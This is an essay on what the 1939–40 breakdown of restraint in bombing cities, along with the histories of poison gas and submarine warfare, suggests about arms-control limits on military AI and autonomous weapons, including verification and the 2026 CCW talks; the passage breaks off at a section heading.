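# How far the collapse of restraint in Second World War city bombing is a guide to limits on AI and autonomous weapons

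## The comparison and the events of 1939–40

In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany each declared that their air forces would attack only military targets. Within about a year, Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities. Some writers on arms control use this failure to judge whether limits on military artificial intelligence (AI) could survive a war. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, give the fullest treatment in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They examine the bombing of cities alongside attempts to control crossbows, poison gas, submarines and land mines, and ask why some limits held and others did not.

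Restraint means not using a weapon, or not using it in a certain way, when one could. It may rest on a treaty, a public pledge, or an unspoken understanding. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, uses nearly the same definition and counts land mines among the existing examples. Much of the AI that armies now use falls outside this definition. In AI-assisted targeting, for example, software proposes or ranks targets, but a person still approves the attack.

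The pledges of 1939 governed how crews used bombers, and no government offered to give its bombers up. A rule about AI-assisted targeting would therefore resemble those pledges more closely than a ban on autonomous weapons would.

### The rules before the war

Delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 wrote the first rule on bombing before anyone had flown an aeroplane. They prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years, but Britain refused to join. As Scharre and Lamberth explain, the delegates worried that balloons could pass over the armies and strike undefended cities behind them, though they had no reason to think a bomb dropped from a balloon was crueller than a cannon shell.

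That ban lapsed in 1905, and the second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, but the renewal had little force. It applied only in a war between states that had accepted it, and it stopped applying once any other state joined either side, according to the text in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1910). Argentina, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria signed but never ratified it, according to the Dutch government's list of parties (*Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*, 1907). Germany, France and Italy, which had all made progress in aeronautics, opposed the renewal. When Germany sent airships over Belgium in 1914, the 1899 ban had expired and Germany had not joined the 1907 one. Scharre and Lamberth therefore make the ban sound stronger than it was when they write that Germany sent the airships despite both prohibitions.

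The great powers supported another rule of 1907. The conference's regulations on land warfare prohibited bombarding undefended towns, villages and buildings "by whatever means", a phrase the delegates chose with aircraft in mind. Because the rule covered only undefended places, it did not protect a city with guns around it, however many civilians lived there.

In 1923 a commission of jurists tried to improve the law with the Hague Rules of Air Warfare. Their draft prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. If a crew could not hit such a target without bombing the population indiscriminately, it was not allowed to bomb. The draft was looser near the front line, where a crew could bomb a town if it had good reason to think the troops inside were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules, although the League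 of Nations appealed to them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China. Binding rules on air attack came only with Additional Protocol I in 1977. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34 the United States proposed abolishing bombing aircraft, but other governments rejected the plan, some because they thought civil aircraft would undermine any ban.

The League's Assembly returned to the subject in September 1938, on a British proposal. According to a minister's answer to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard (1939), 49 states were represented. They approved the principles that deliberately bombing civilians was illegal, that airmen had to aim at legitimate military objectives they could identify, and that they had to take care not to hit nearby civilians through negligence. A note in The Spectator, *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938), said the proposals had "little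 more than a melancholy academic interest". The magazine's writer thought such an agreement was worth having only if it was practicable and governments trusted one another to observe it. Scharre and Lamberth's tests, from 2022, are similar.

The last appeal came on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. Roosevelt (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, a telegram also sent to Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw, asked each government to affirm that its forces would under no circumstances bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, on the understanding that its opponents would observe the same rule.

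Britain, France and Germany all accepted the appeal, but each attached a condition. The American ambassador in Paris relayed the French answer that evening in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1939). France said it had already ordered its commanders to bomb only military objectives, but reserved the right to act as it saw fit if the enemy did otherwise. The British government (1939), in a joint declaration with France dated 3 September, promised to spare civilians and made the same reservation. Hitler wrote that he endorsed the appeal unconditionally, but also called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces keep to the rule. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, read Hitler's reply to the House of Lords, and the text is in Hansard.

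In September 1939 there were therefore only parallel declarations, which could loosely be called an agreement. Each side could drop its declaration after a breach by the other. None included a provision for bombs that fell in the wrong place by mistake, or a way to decide whether a breach had happened.

### From Warsaw to the Blitz

Germany bombed Polish towns from the start of the invasion. By 18 September Roosevelt was writing, in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939), that the reports had shocked him, although earlier replies had given him hope. Germany argued that the 1907 rule did not protect Warsaw because the city was defended. *The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (Kirk, 1939) relays a communiqué blaming the Polish authorities, who had called on townspeople to resist inside their towns. In the House of Lords, Lord Strabolgi asked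 whether the German pledge applied to Poland at all or only to the war with Britain. According to Hansard, Halifax could find no such limit in the pledge's wording, which was all he had to go on.

Scharre and Lamberth suspect that Germany treated Poland and Britain differently simply because Poland could not hit back. The Polish air force managed only one raid on Germany, against a factory in Ohlau. Hitler forbade air attacks even on the Royal Navy unless the British attacked first, because he did not want Germany to provoke an air war. Britain bombed German ships but not targets on land. According to a Shepherd Express review of *The Bombers and the Bombed*, by the historian Richard Overy, the British military had concluded in August 1939 that bombing a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target was clearly illegal.

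This lasted until Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, the date to which Overy traces the bombing war, as Tobias Grey notes in a review of another of his books. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. In Scharre and Lamberth's account, the attack changed British thinking, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) then began to bomb oil, rail and industrial targets in Germany, from Hamburg and Bremen to Frankfurt and Mannheim. But Overy, in OUPblog's *The Battle of Britain and the Blitz*, puts the first of these raids, against Mönchengladbach, on the night of 11/12 May, before the attack on Rotterdam, and says that the RAF then struck in or near German towns on every night when conditions allowed. Rotterdam may therefore explain why Britain widened a bombing campaign it had already begun.

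The British crews had orders to hit military targets, but they navigated and aimed so badly that in practice they were bombing towns. Germany answered with small raids, which its commanders still tried to limit through the summer. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, told his force to attack industry and air force targets and to avoid unnecessary loss of civilian life. In Directive 17, of 1 August 1940, Hitler ordered the bombers to attack the RAF, its airfields and supplies, and the aircraft industry. He reserved for himself the decision on whether to order terror attacks as a reprisal.

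On the night of 24 August German bombs fell on London. Scharre and Lamberth give the usual story, in which several crews got lost in the dark and bombed the centre of the city by mistake. But Ian Kershaw, in a passage from his biography of Hitler quoted in *The Blitz*, writes that 100 aircraft attacked the East End, apparently under a loosely worded directive from Göring. Overy writes that bombs had been falling in and around London since the middle of the month.

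The sequence after that night is clearer. On 25 August the RAF raided Berlin. The National WWII Museum's *The Blitz of 1940* lists the targets as Tempelhof airfield and a Siemens works. Four days later the RAF returned and hit a railway station. Hitler replied in a speech that World War II Today (2025) dates to 4 September. He said that if the British dropped a few thousand kilograms of bombs, Germany would drop hundreds of thousands in a night, and if they attacked German cities on a large scale, "we will eradicate their cities."

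The first great raid on London, on 7 September, killed 430 people and injured 1,600, according to the London Museum's *Black Saturday*. Bombers returned for 57 nights in a row, and the campaign, which the British called the Blitz, lasted until May 1941. Overy puts the dead at 43,000, including 28,000 in London; in an interview with Rees he rounds the total to 40,000. The figure of about 50,000 in *The Blitz* covers deaths from German bombing of Britain over the whole war.

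Overy disagrees with Scharre and Lamberth, who describe both countries as turning to terror bombing to break the other's will. He says that Hitler rejected simple terror bombing, and that the Luftwaffe aimed at docks, warehouses, food and oil stocks and aircraft factories, but made no effort to spare the people who lived beside them. He also says that German commanders had already ordered the final raids on London as preparation for an invasion and then presented the first of them as vengeance, so how much the stray bombs of August caused is open to dispute.

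### Scharre and Lamberth's argument

In outline, the argument from this history to AI has six steps:

1. A limit on a weapon holds when states want it and are able to keep it. Scharre and Lamberth call these conditions desirability and feasibility.
2. States want a limit when the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror covers cruel wounds, harm to civilians and danger to political stability, but military value counts for most.
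3. States can keep a limit when it is clear, when their own forces can obey it, when each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and when few enough states have to agree.
4. In 1939–40 Britain and Germany wanted to keep the bombing away from civilians, and the limit failed because it was not feasible.
5. Military AI presents similar obstacles.
6. A ban on all military AI is therefore unlikely to work, though limits on particular uses might.

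Scharre and Lamberth find that a limit's legal status has hardly any bearing on whether states keep it in war, and that armies hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. The events of 1939 fit this well. Hitler's one pledge made no exception for Poland, but he treated Poland quite differently from the country that could bomb him.

The claim that both sides wanted the limit is less secure. Scharre and Lamberth themselves describe how Britain spent the years before the war building a long-range bomber force, on the theory that attacks on cities would break civilian morale. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, put the effect on morale at twenty times the material damage, apparently without evidence. Scharre and Lamberth reply that by 1939 no political leader on either side expected bombing to bring a quick surrender. That may be so, but they define desirability by the value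 states believe a weapon has, and a government that had invested so much in bombers did not believe they were worthless. Britain wanted restraint on the terms of its declaration, for as long as Germany also observed the limit.

The limit on bombing passed some tests of feasibility. Few states had to agree to it, and the bombing of a city could be detected without inspectors. It failed on clarity because it permitted bombing in some places but not in others, whereas the ban on poison gas made no such distinction. It also failed on the ability to comply, because crews could not reliably hit their targets and the factories, ports and railway yards stood among houses.

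AI poses somewhat different problems. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with civilian and military uses, so many states and companies can obtain it and many states would have to join any agreement. Its boundaries are also vague. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which no state could have kept or even defined. Because AI is new, governments do not yet know how useful it will be in battle or how much harm it will do, but many already consider it decisive. Verification may be the worst difficulty. A guided missile looks the same from outside whatever software it carries, and a state could show inspectors the permitted software and replace it after they left. The problem AI shares with bombing is therefore mainly that of setting clear limits. Verifying compliance and bringing in all the necessary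 parties look harder for AI than they were for bombing.

Scharre and Lamberth put their hope in narrow limits that an outsider can check. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, because an outsider can see a drone's size and weapons but not its software. Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. States could also try to control the supply of advanced chips, or agree on how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships. For rules on behaviour, they offer as a model the restrictions on bombing cities, which also governed how bombers were used without limiting the aircraft themselves. The choice is odd, because those restrictions collapsed in 1940. However, the naval rules they have in mind would also apply in peacetime and in crises, when they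 think complicated rules are more likely to succeed than in war.

Bombing is only part of their comparison. They see the closest parallel to the present in the whole effort to control the weapons of the industrial age, from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets, to the eve of the Second World War. They list seventeen years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control. The limits on submarines and bombers collapsed in war, but the ban on exploding bullets survived in spirit, and the 1925 ban on gas largely held on the battlefields of the Second World War. A forecast for AI based only on the bombing of cities therefore relies on one failure from a mixed record.

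### Who else uses the comparison

Most other writers who look to history for guidance on military AI use cases other than city bombing. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, draws her lessons from expanding bullets and chemical weapons, and mentions aircraft only in a list of inventions that once alarmed people. She adds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power, which the bomber would have illustrated well. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. They take the biological weapons treaty, which has no verification system, as a warning. Their model is the cluster munitions treaty, which a coalition of willing states negotiated without waiting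 for the major powers.

A bombing of civilians before the Second World War is central to *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026). In April 1937, German aircraft fighting for Franco in the Spanish Civil War destroyed the Basque town of Guernica. The paper takes its title from an essay by a former employee of Palantir, an American company that supplies targeting software. The essayist saw the use of AI in recent wars as a prelude to something worse, as Guernica was to the bombing of the 1940s. Most of the cases the paper discusses, in Gaza and Iran, involve AI-assisted targeting, not autonomous weapons. An officer formally approves each strike but has too little time and too little insight into the software to judge its recommendations.

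Küsters and Conradie use Guernica to reject the excuse that rules could not keep up with a new technology. One could say that the town was a legitimate target under the doctrines of the day and that the law had not caught up with the aeroplane. People now say similarly that nobody can write good rules for AI until the harm is visible, and that by then armies depend on the technology too much to give it up. Küsters and Conradie argue that researchers had described the main dangers years before armies put these systems into use, including operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and that governments could have organised human control properly but chose not to.

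This lesson differs from Scharre and Lamberth's because it concerns armies that never tried to hold back, whereas the governments of 1939–40 tried for a time and failed. The two papers agree that reciprocity matters. Küsters and Conradie think that Western limits on military AI make strategic sense only if they come with international commitments that each side can verify, since otherwise a state that keeps the rules puts itself at a disadvantage. Britain, France and Germany had the same worry in September 1939, and the only protection any of them wrote into its pledge was the freedom to abandon it.

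## Clear limits: bombing, poison gas and military software

Britain and Germany held large stocks of poison gas during the war, but neither used it in battle, even as they destroyed each other's cities with explosives. Scharre and Lamberth draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) to explain why the limit on gas held while the limit on bombing cities collapsed.

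Schelling considers enemies who both want to limit a war but cannot talk freely. Each would accept any of several limits rather than have none, and knows that the other would too. Each therefore tries to pick the limit that the other expects it to pick. They can settle only on a limit that stands out from the alternatives, which Schelling calls a focal point. It need not be fair, so long as both sides can see that it is the obvious choice. A threshold in war is a focal point simple enough for enemies to recognise without negotiating. A retreating army, for example, can make a stand at a river because both sides see the river as the place to stop. If it retreats beyond the river, nothing marks the next stopping place, and the enemy will expect the retreat to go on.

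"No gas" is a line of this kind, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Schelling lists several limits that enemies might have tried, such as using gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some might have been fairer than a complete ban, but neither side could have known which limit the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of agreeing on any. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in a later book, *Arms and Influence*. In the extracts in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he asks why a country that had used ten nuclear weapons should stop before the eleventh.

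Schelling claimed little predictive power for the idea. He thought it helped people see where to look for the terms of an agreement, but gave them no new reason to think one was likely.

### Why gas stayed unused and bombing spread

Every limit on bombing still allowed some bombing. The early practice of attacking mostly ships was a fairly good threshold, since Schelling names the water's edge as a rare place where an advance is not a matter of degree. Once the Royal Air Force began to bomb targets on land in Germany, the only limit left was the distinction between a railway yard and the streets around it. Neither side could point to an obvious stopping place between bombing railway yards and bombing whole districts.

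However, Britain crossed the limit at the water's edge deliberately, after Germany had attacked in the west, and not because the limit was unclear. A clear threshold helps enemies to find a limit, but it does not give them a reason to keep to it once the war changes.

The history of gas supports Schelling's argument better. The Hague declaration of 1899 was in effect a "some gas" rule, because it covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915 German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and when others protested, Germany replied that the declaration did not mention canisters. British troops did the same at Loos a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the distinction and prohibited all use of gas in war, and this time the major powers mostly complied.

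Comparing gas use in the two world wars does not cleanly test whether clear limits hold, because armies learned a good deal about gas between the wars. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and caused few deaths among troops with protective equipment. When Britain planned for a German invasion in the Second World War, it intended to use explosives on the beaches because it thought they would work better than gas. It considered gas for ports that the enemy had captured, where the dockworkers would have no masks. Scharre and Lamberth think what armies had learned was the main reason they used gas in the first war and not in the second. They call the 1925 treaty helpful but not decisive.

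Low military value might also explain why the limit on gas outlasted the limit on bombing. Scharre and Lamberth reject this because attacks on cities were largely ineffective too. But the relevant comparison is between gas and bombers in all their uses. A rule for air warfare as simple as "no gas" would have required governments to give up bombing entirely, and bombers were useful against ships, armies and railways, whatever they achieved against cities. Gas had some value, if only because it forced the enemy to fight in masks, but armies could do without it. The low value of gas and the clarity of its limit are therefore compatible explanations, because states can accept the simplest rule for a weapon they do not much need. That makes gas a discouraging precedent for AI if governments are right to think AI decisive.

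The limit on gas was also easier to keep because gas stayed in stockpiles and political leaders decided whether anyone would use it. Aircrews carried bombs every night, so a lost crew could break the rule on cities by mistake. It could not use gas by mistake, because its plane carried none. Autonomous weapons would be like bombs in this respect, since armies want them for everyday use at the front.

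Fear of reprisal also mattered. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust, although the rule "no gas" was just as clear in those cases.

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* offers a counterexample to the emphasis on simplicity. He describes the detailed Geneva rules on prisoners of war and the marking of hospitals, and finds that warring countries kept to them to a remarkable extent. Governments had settled the details before the war, so nobody had to guess at them during it, and each side held prisoners whom it could treat well or badly in return. Scharre and Lamberth note something similar about the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which state a flat prohibition and hide the exceptions in the definitions. A detailed agreement on autonomous weapons could work too, provided states finished it in peacetime and could tell whether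 others were keeping it.

### Seeing a breach

The comparison with bombing starts to mislead at the second condition. Whether a rule is clear is a separate question from whether anyone can see a breach. In 1940 the rule on bombing was a matter of degree. Everyone could see that bombs had fallen on London or Berlin, but people argued over whether anyone had ordered the bombing. The ban on gas was clear, and a breach would be easy to see. Because the 1925 protocol let states keep their stocks, nobody needed to inspect a depot, and each side had only to notice whether the enemy had used gas against it.

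A limit on military software may be hard to define, and breaches may be hard to detect. "No AI" is too vague to be a threshold. Even under a well-drafted ban on autonomous weapons, a drone that a soldier flies by remote control and one that picks its own targets can have the same body, camera and warhead, so they look the same to the people under attack. An army might find evidence of autonomy in wreckage, or see a drone keep choosing targets after its radio link was jammed, but the other side could dispute such evidence. AI-assisted targeting would be even harder to detect, because the software runs in a headquarters and an ordinary aircraft may carry out the strike.

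AI therefore resembles bombing in lacking an obvious threshold, but only partly, because some narrower limits on AI could be quite clear. Breaches of limits on AI would also be harder to see than breaches in bombing were. This is probably the more serious problem, because fear of reprisal can restrain a government only if it expects the enemy to notice what it has done.

### Four remedies and their weaknesses

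Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways round this difficulty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) discusses them again, with more detail on computer chips.

**Inspections.** Letting outsiders examine the software in weapons would show a rival where those weapons were vulnerable. A state could also replace the software after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre discuss two possible fixes for this second problem. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors to any change in its code, or the manufacturer could build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. The monitoring device would require further technical advances. And if a state made a routine software improvement on the eve of a conflict, its rivals might take the alert as a sign that it was breaking the agreement.

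An agreement could restrict a weapon's size, range or warhead without restricting its software. These physical features are easy to see and slow to change. But the limit would also cover weapons that nobody objects to, so states would have to give up more than the danger requires.

Rules on observable behaviour, like those proposed for autonomous ships, cannot work where there is no such behaviour to watch, as with the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. A software update could also change a system's behaviour overnight, so a good record would be weak evidence of how it would act in the next encounter.

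**Limits on computing hardware.** Advanced AI chips are physical objects, and a few countries control important steps in making them. Developers need thousands of chips to train the largest models, so even controls that let some chips through could keep a state from assembling enough. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and training takes less as methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, it falls to about one four-thousandth in nine years. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting the newest and largest models than to limiting the software a small autonomous weapon needs to recognise a vehicle or a person. They may also push the excluded country to build its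 own chip industry.

Scharre and Lamberth's proposed ban on all small armed drones is an example of a physical limit. If an agreement banned only autonomous ones, a patrol that saw a small armed drone overhead could not tell whether it was legal. Under the wider ban, seeing that the drone was armed would be enough to identify a violation, and a photograph or a piece of wreckage could serve as evidence.

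The wider ban would need a figure for weight or size, because "small" is a matter of degree. The figure could be arbitrary, like the line of latitude that divided Korea, as long as everyone knew it in advance. The greater obstacle is that armies in Ukraine and elsewhere already depend on remotely piloted drones, which the ban would also cover. Soldiers can also fix explosives to shop-bought drones, so a state could keep a large stock of civilian drones and arm them once a war began.

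### Dual use, then and now

Governments had a similar worry about civil aircraft when they rejected the American plan of 1932 to abolish bombers. Scharre and Lamberth say that civilian use was not why limits on aircraft failed, and that a complete ban might have succeeded where rules on use did not. They are right about the rules of 1939–40, but their argument does not fit the complete ban that governments considered in 1932.

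The ports, railways and factories that bombers attacked also had both civilian and military uses, which is largely why the bombing rule was so hard to draw. Dual use is an old obstacle to arms control, and states managed to ban gas while keeping their chemical industries, so AI's dual uses do not by themselves show that limits are hopeless.

Software is easier to copy than aircraft. A state that scrapped its bombers would have needed years to replace them, and even airliners took some work to convert, whereas a state could restore a deleted targeting program from a copy the same day. Many more people can also hold copies. Only a few governments had large bomber forces in 1939, but private companies develop much of today's AI, and some release it to the public. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, early systems that generated text and images, appeared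 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but somebody leaked it on the forum 4chan. A treaty that covered every government would still leave such copies in circulation.

However, a program needs a weapon to carry it. Drones, warheads and launchers cost money and take up space, and states can count them much as they once counted aircraft. That is a good reason to prefer limits on physical weapons wherever armies would accept them.

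### The lines now proposed

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent three years on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

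The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted firmer prohibitions. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and on those that target people. In August 2026 it urged the experts to keep everything in their draft and proposed further elements for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). One would prohibit systems "designed or used to target humans directly". Another would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A lorry or a railway station becomes a military target only through its use or position, so this rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the kind of dual-use targets that caused so much trouble in 1940.

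The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarising it the following week. The report affirms that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and requires "control and human judgment" sufficient to comply with it. It also requires that users be able to understand a system's likely effects, and includes provisions on reducing risk and on who is responsible.

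The definition shows how hard it is to draw a line that outsiders can check. Another protocol of the CCW prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Scharre and Lamberth recommend this focus on intended purpose for new technologies, because nobody can predict their technical details. The experts considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. In a United Nations transcript of the session just before the adoption, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. A state therefore cannot escape it by declaring that its weapon is meant for something else. But outsiders cannot see a capability that lies in software. The chair also distinguished a weapon directed at a particular formation, which personnel have identified, from one that is given a class of targets and itself selects which to attack. The same missile might be used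 either way, depending on what its users had decided beforehand.

Several governments made clear how little the text would bind them. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Turkey said that the wording did not require constant direct control and created no new obligations. It also said that nothing in the report required states to share source code, which inspectors of military software would probably need. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on what was left.

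The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. While it was under way, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Governments could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but they did agree to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, whose legal status remains open (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status has little effect on conduct in war, which limit the text sets will matter more than whether it becomes a treaty.

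| Proposed limit | Is the line clear? | Could an enemy see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No small armed drones | Yes, once states agree on a size | Usually, from sightings or wreckage |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Yes, in most cases | Rarely, because a remote pilot could make the same attack |
| Autonomous attacks only on objects military by nature | Mostly | In part: the target is visible, but not who or what chose it |
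| No unpredictable autonomous weapons | No, since predictability is a matter of degree | Rarely |
| "Control and human judgment" over every system | No, since states disagree on how much they need | Rarely |

The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closer than any other current diplomatic proposal to a threshold in Schelling's sense. People and objects differ in kind, and a soldier could grasp the rule without reading the treaty. Its weakness is that a victim's own side could seldom prove that software had chosen the target. A ban on small armed drones would be much easier to check, but it would take away a weapon armies already rely on, whereas in 1939 they could do without gas.

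## Accidents, retaliation and speed

The pledges of 1939 made no provision for mistakes, and the usual account of their collapse begins with the accidental bombing of London on the night of 24 August 1940. If an accident ended that restraint, a software failure could end limits on AI in the same way.

Escalation is deliberate when a government decides to go further than before. It is accidental when it begins with an event nobody ordered, such as a crew bombing the wrong town. It is inadvertent whenever neither side wanted it, even if it began with a deliberate act whose effect somebody misjudged. One episode can combine these types, as when the enemy retaliates on purpose for an accidental bombing.

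Reciprocity, or treating the enemy as it treats you, can sustain restraint or end it. Scharre and Lamberth give an example of fear of reprisal leading to restraint. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. But a threat of reprisal is credible only if the state will carry it out, and doing so breaks the limit a second time. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that the 1925 gas protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy violated it. Under such a condition, a mistake can end a limit that both sides still want.

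### Did stray bombs end the restraint?

*The Battle of Britain*, a magazine article by Lock, gives the popular version, in which Churchill took the stray bombs for a deliberate attack and retaliated against Berlin. In this account, the reprisal so enraged Hitler that he switched the Luftwaffe's attacks from the RAF's airfields to British cities. Scharre and Lamberth also blame "accident, miscalculation, and emotion". In their view, each government believed it was responding to the other, neither had decided that bombing cities had become useful, and they could not return to restraint.

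Earlier events in 1940 do not fit this account well. The RAF had been bombing German towns since May, and German commanders, according to Overy, had their own reasons for the September raids. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, cites a minute of 20 July, well before the stray bombs fell, in which Churchill asked about bombing Berlin in reply to an attack on London and gave 1 September as a date to plan for. The date suggests that he may not have been waiting for a provocation, although a government that feared an attack on London would have prepared in much the same way.

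Churchill also had reason to suspect that the bombing of London was a mistake. By Legro's account, twelve aircraft bound for factories and refineries about twenty miles east of London overshot, did light damage and killed four people. Legro adds that Britain may have known from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, but this claim rests on a book by David Irving and an interview that nobody has corroborated. Another theory is that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw the Luftwaffe away from the RAF's airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence for it and points out that Britain's fighter force was in better shape on 24 August than two weeks later.

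The stray bombs are probably why Britain attacked Berlin on 25 August rather than some weeks later, but other causes had by then made both air forces ready to bomb each other's cities.

### Why some accidents spread and others did not

Legro, a political scientist, asks why some accidents in the war led to escalation while governments let others pass. He compares Britain and Germany in three kinds of warfare that states had condemned between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. He attributes the difference to organisational culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that has built its plans around a forbidden method will take an enemy's accident as proof of intent and press for retaliation in kind, while one that dislikes the method will accept the enemy's excuse and try to keep the incident quiet.

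His bombing case begins with the first British raid, on Mönchengladbach, which may have been an accident. The British government approved a wider offensive on 15 May. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, but the Luftwaffe did not retaliate, even though the German security service reported the raids. One of Hitler's generals later recalled that Hitler had blamed the attacks on someone panicking during the battle for France, or on the RAF acting on its own.

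Legro attributes this calm to the Luftwaffe's doctrine, which ranked destroying the enemy's air force first, helping the army and navy second, and attacking industry and cities a distant third. The RAF's leaders put attacks on industry and cities first. They had lobbied for an offensive against Germany since the invasion of France, and their intelligence officers reported large effects on German morale on little evidence. Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May, but by 8 July he saw no way to win without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". Legro concludes that Churchill had adopted the RAF's beliefs, along with the only plans it had ready.

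In the submarine cases, each navy's culture influenced even the accidents. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, despite strict orders to spare passenger ships. The captain said he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser zigzagging without lights, but the evening was clear, her lights were on and she was not zigzagging. Hitler and the head of his navy refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible. Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews to attack merchant shipping and never miss a chance, thought it quite possible. The Royal Navy trained its submariners to hunt warships, and their first accident was sinking another British submarine. In December a British submarine had the German liner *Bremen* in its sights but surfaced to order her to stop, as the law required.

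With gas, both armies worked to keep accidents small. When Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed German soldiers with mustard gas in 1939, the German command assumed that nobody senior had ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas contributed to the deaths of about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies censored the reports. At Anzio, a beachhead south of Rome, a German shell struck an Allied store and sent gas drifting towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent that the release was an accident, and the German officer believed him. (Legro dates this to 1943, but the Allies landed at Anzio in January 1944.)

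Legro tests four theories against seven episodes. His own fits all seven and no other fits more than three, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because he knew the outcomes when he worked out what each theory predicted. The two parts of his bombing case also differ, since the May raids hit industrial towns during a great land battle and the August bombs hit a capital. Legro accepts that German restraint was partly due to Hitler's continuing hope for peace with Britain. At Bari and Anzio the gas came from Allied stores, so neither side had an enemy breach to avenge. His theory also does not easily explain why an air force supposedly uninterested in bombing cities began eight months of bombing them in September. If Kershaw is right that the August attack on London followed a loosely worded order, it was not a simple accident.

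Legro shows that an accident does not determine whether the other side retaliates. Germany did not retaliate for real attacks on its towns in May, but Britain retaliated for a small and probably mistaken German attack in August.

The two accounts suggest different precautions for AI. If accidents end restraint, armies should focus on testing, fail-safes and limits on where autonomous weapons may operate. If Legro is right, governments also need to ask which of these weapons their forces are eager to use, since an army that wants to use a weapon is unlikely to excuse an enemy's mistake with it. He proposed that civilian experts, with authority from the top of government, review military plans. For AI, such a review could check whether commanders have prepared a limited response to a stray attack.

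### How small errors add up

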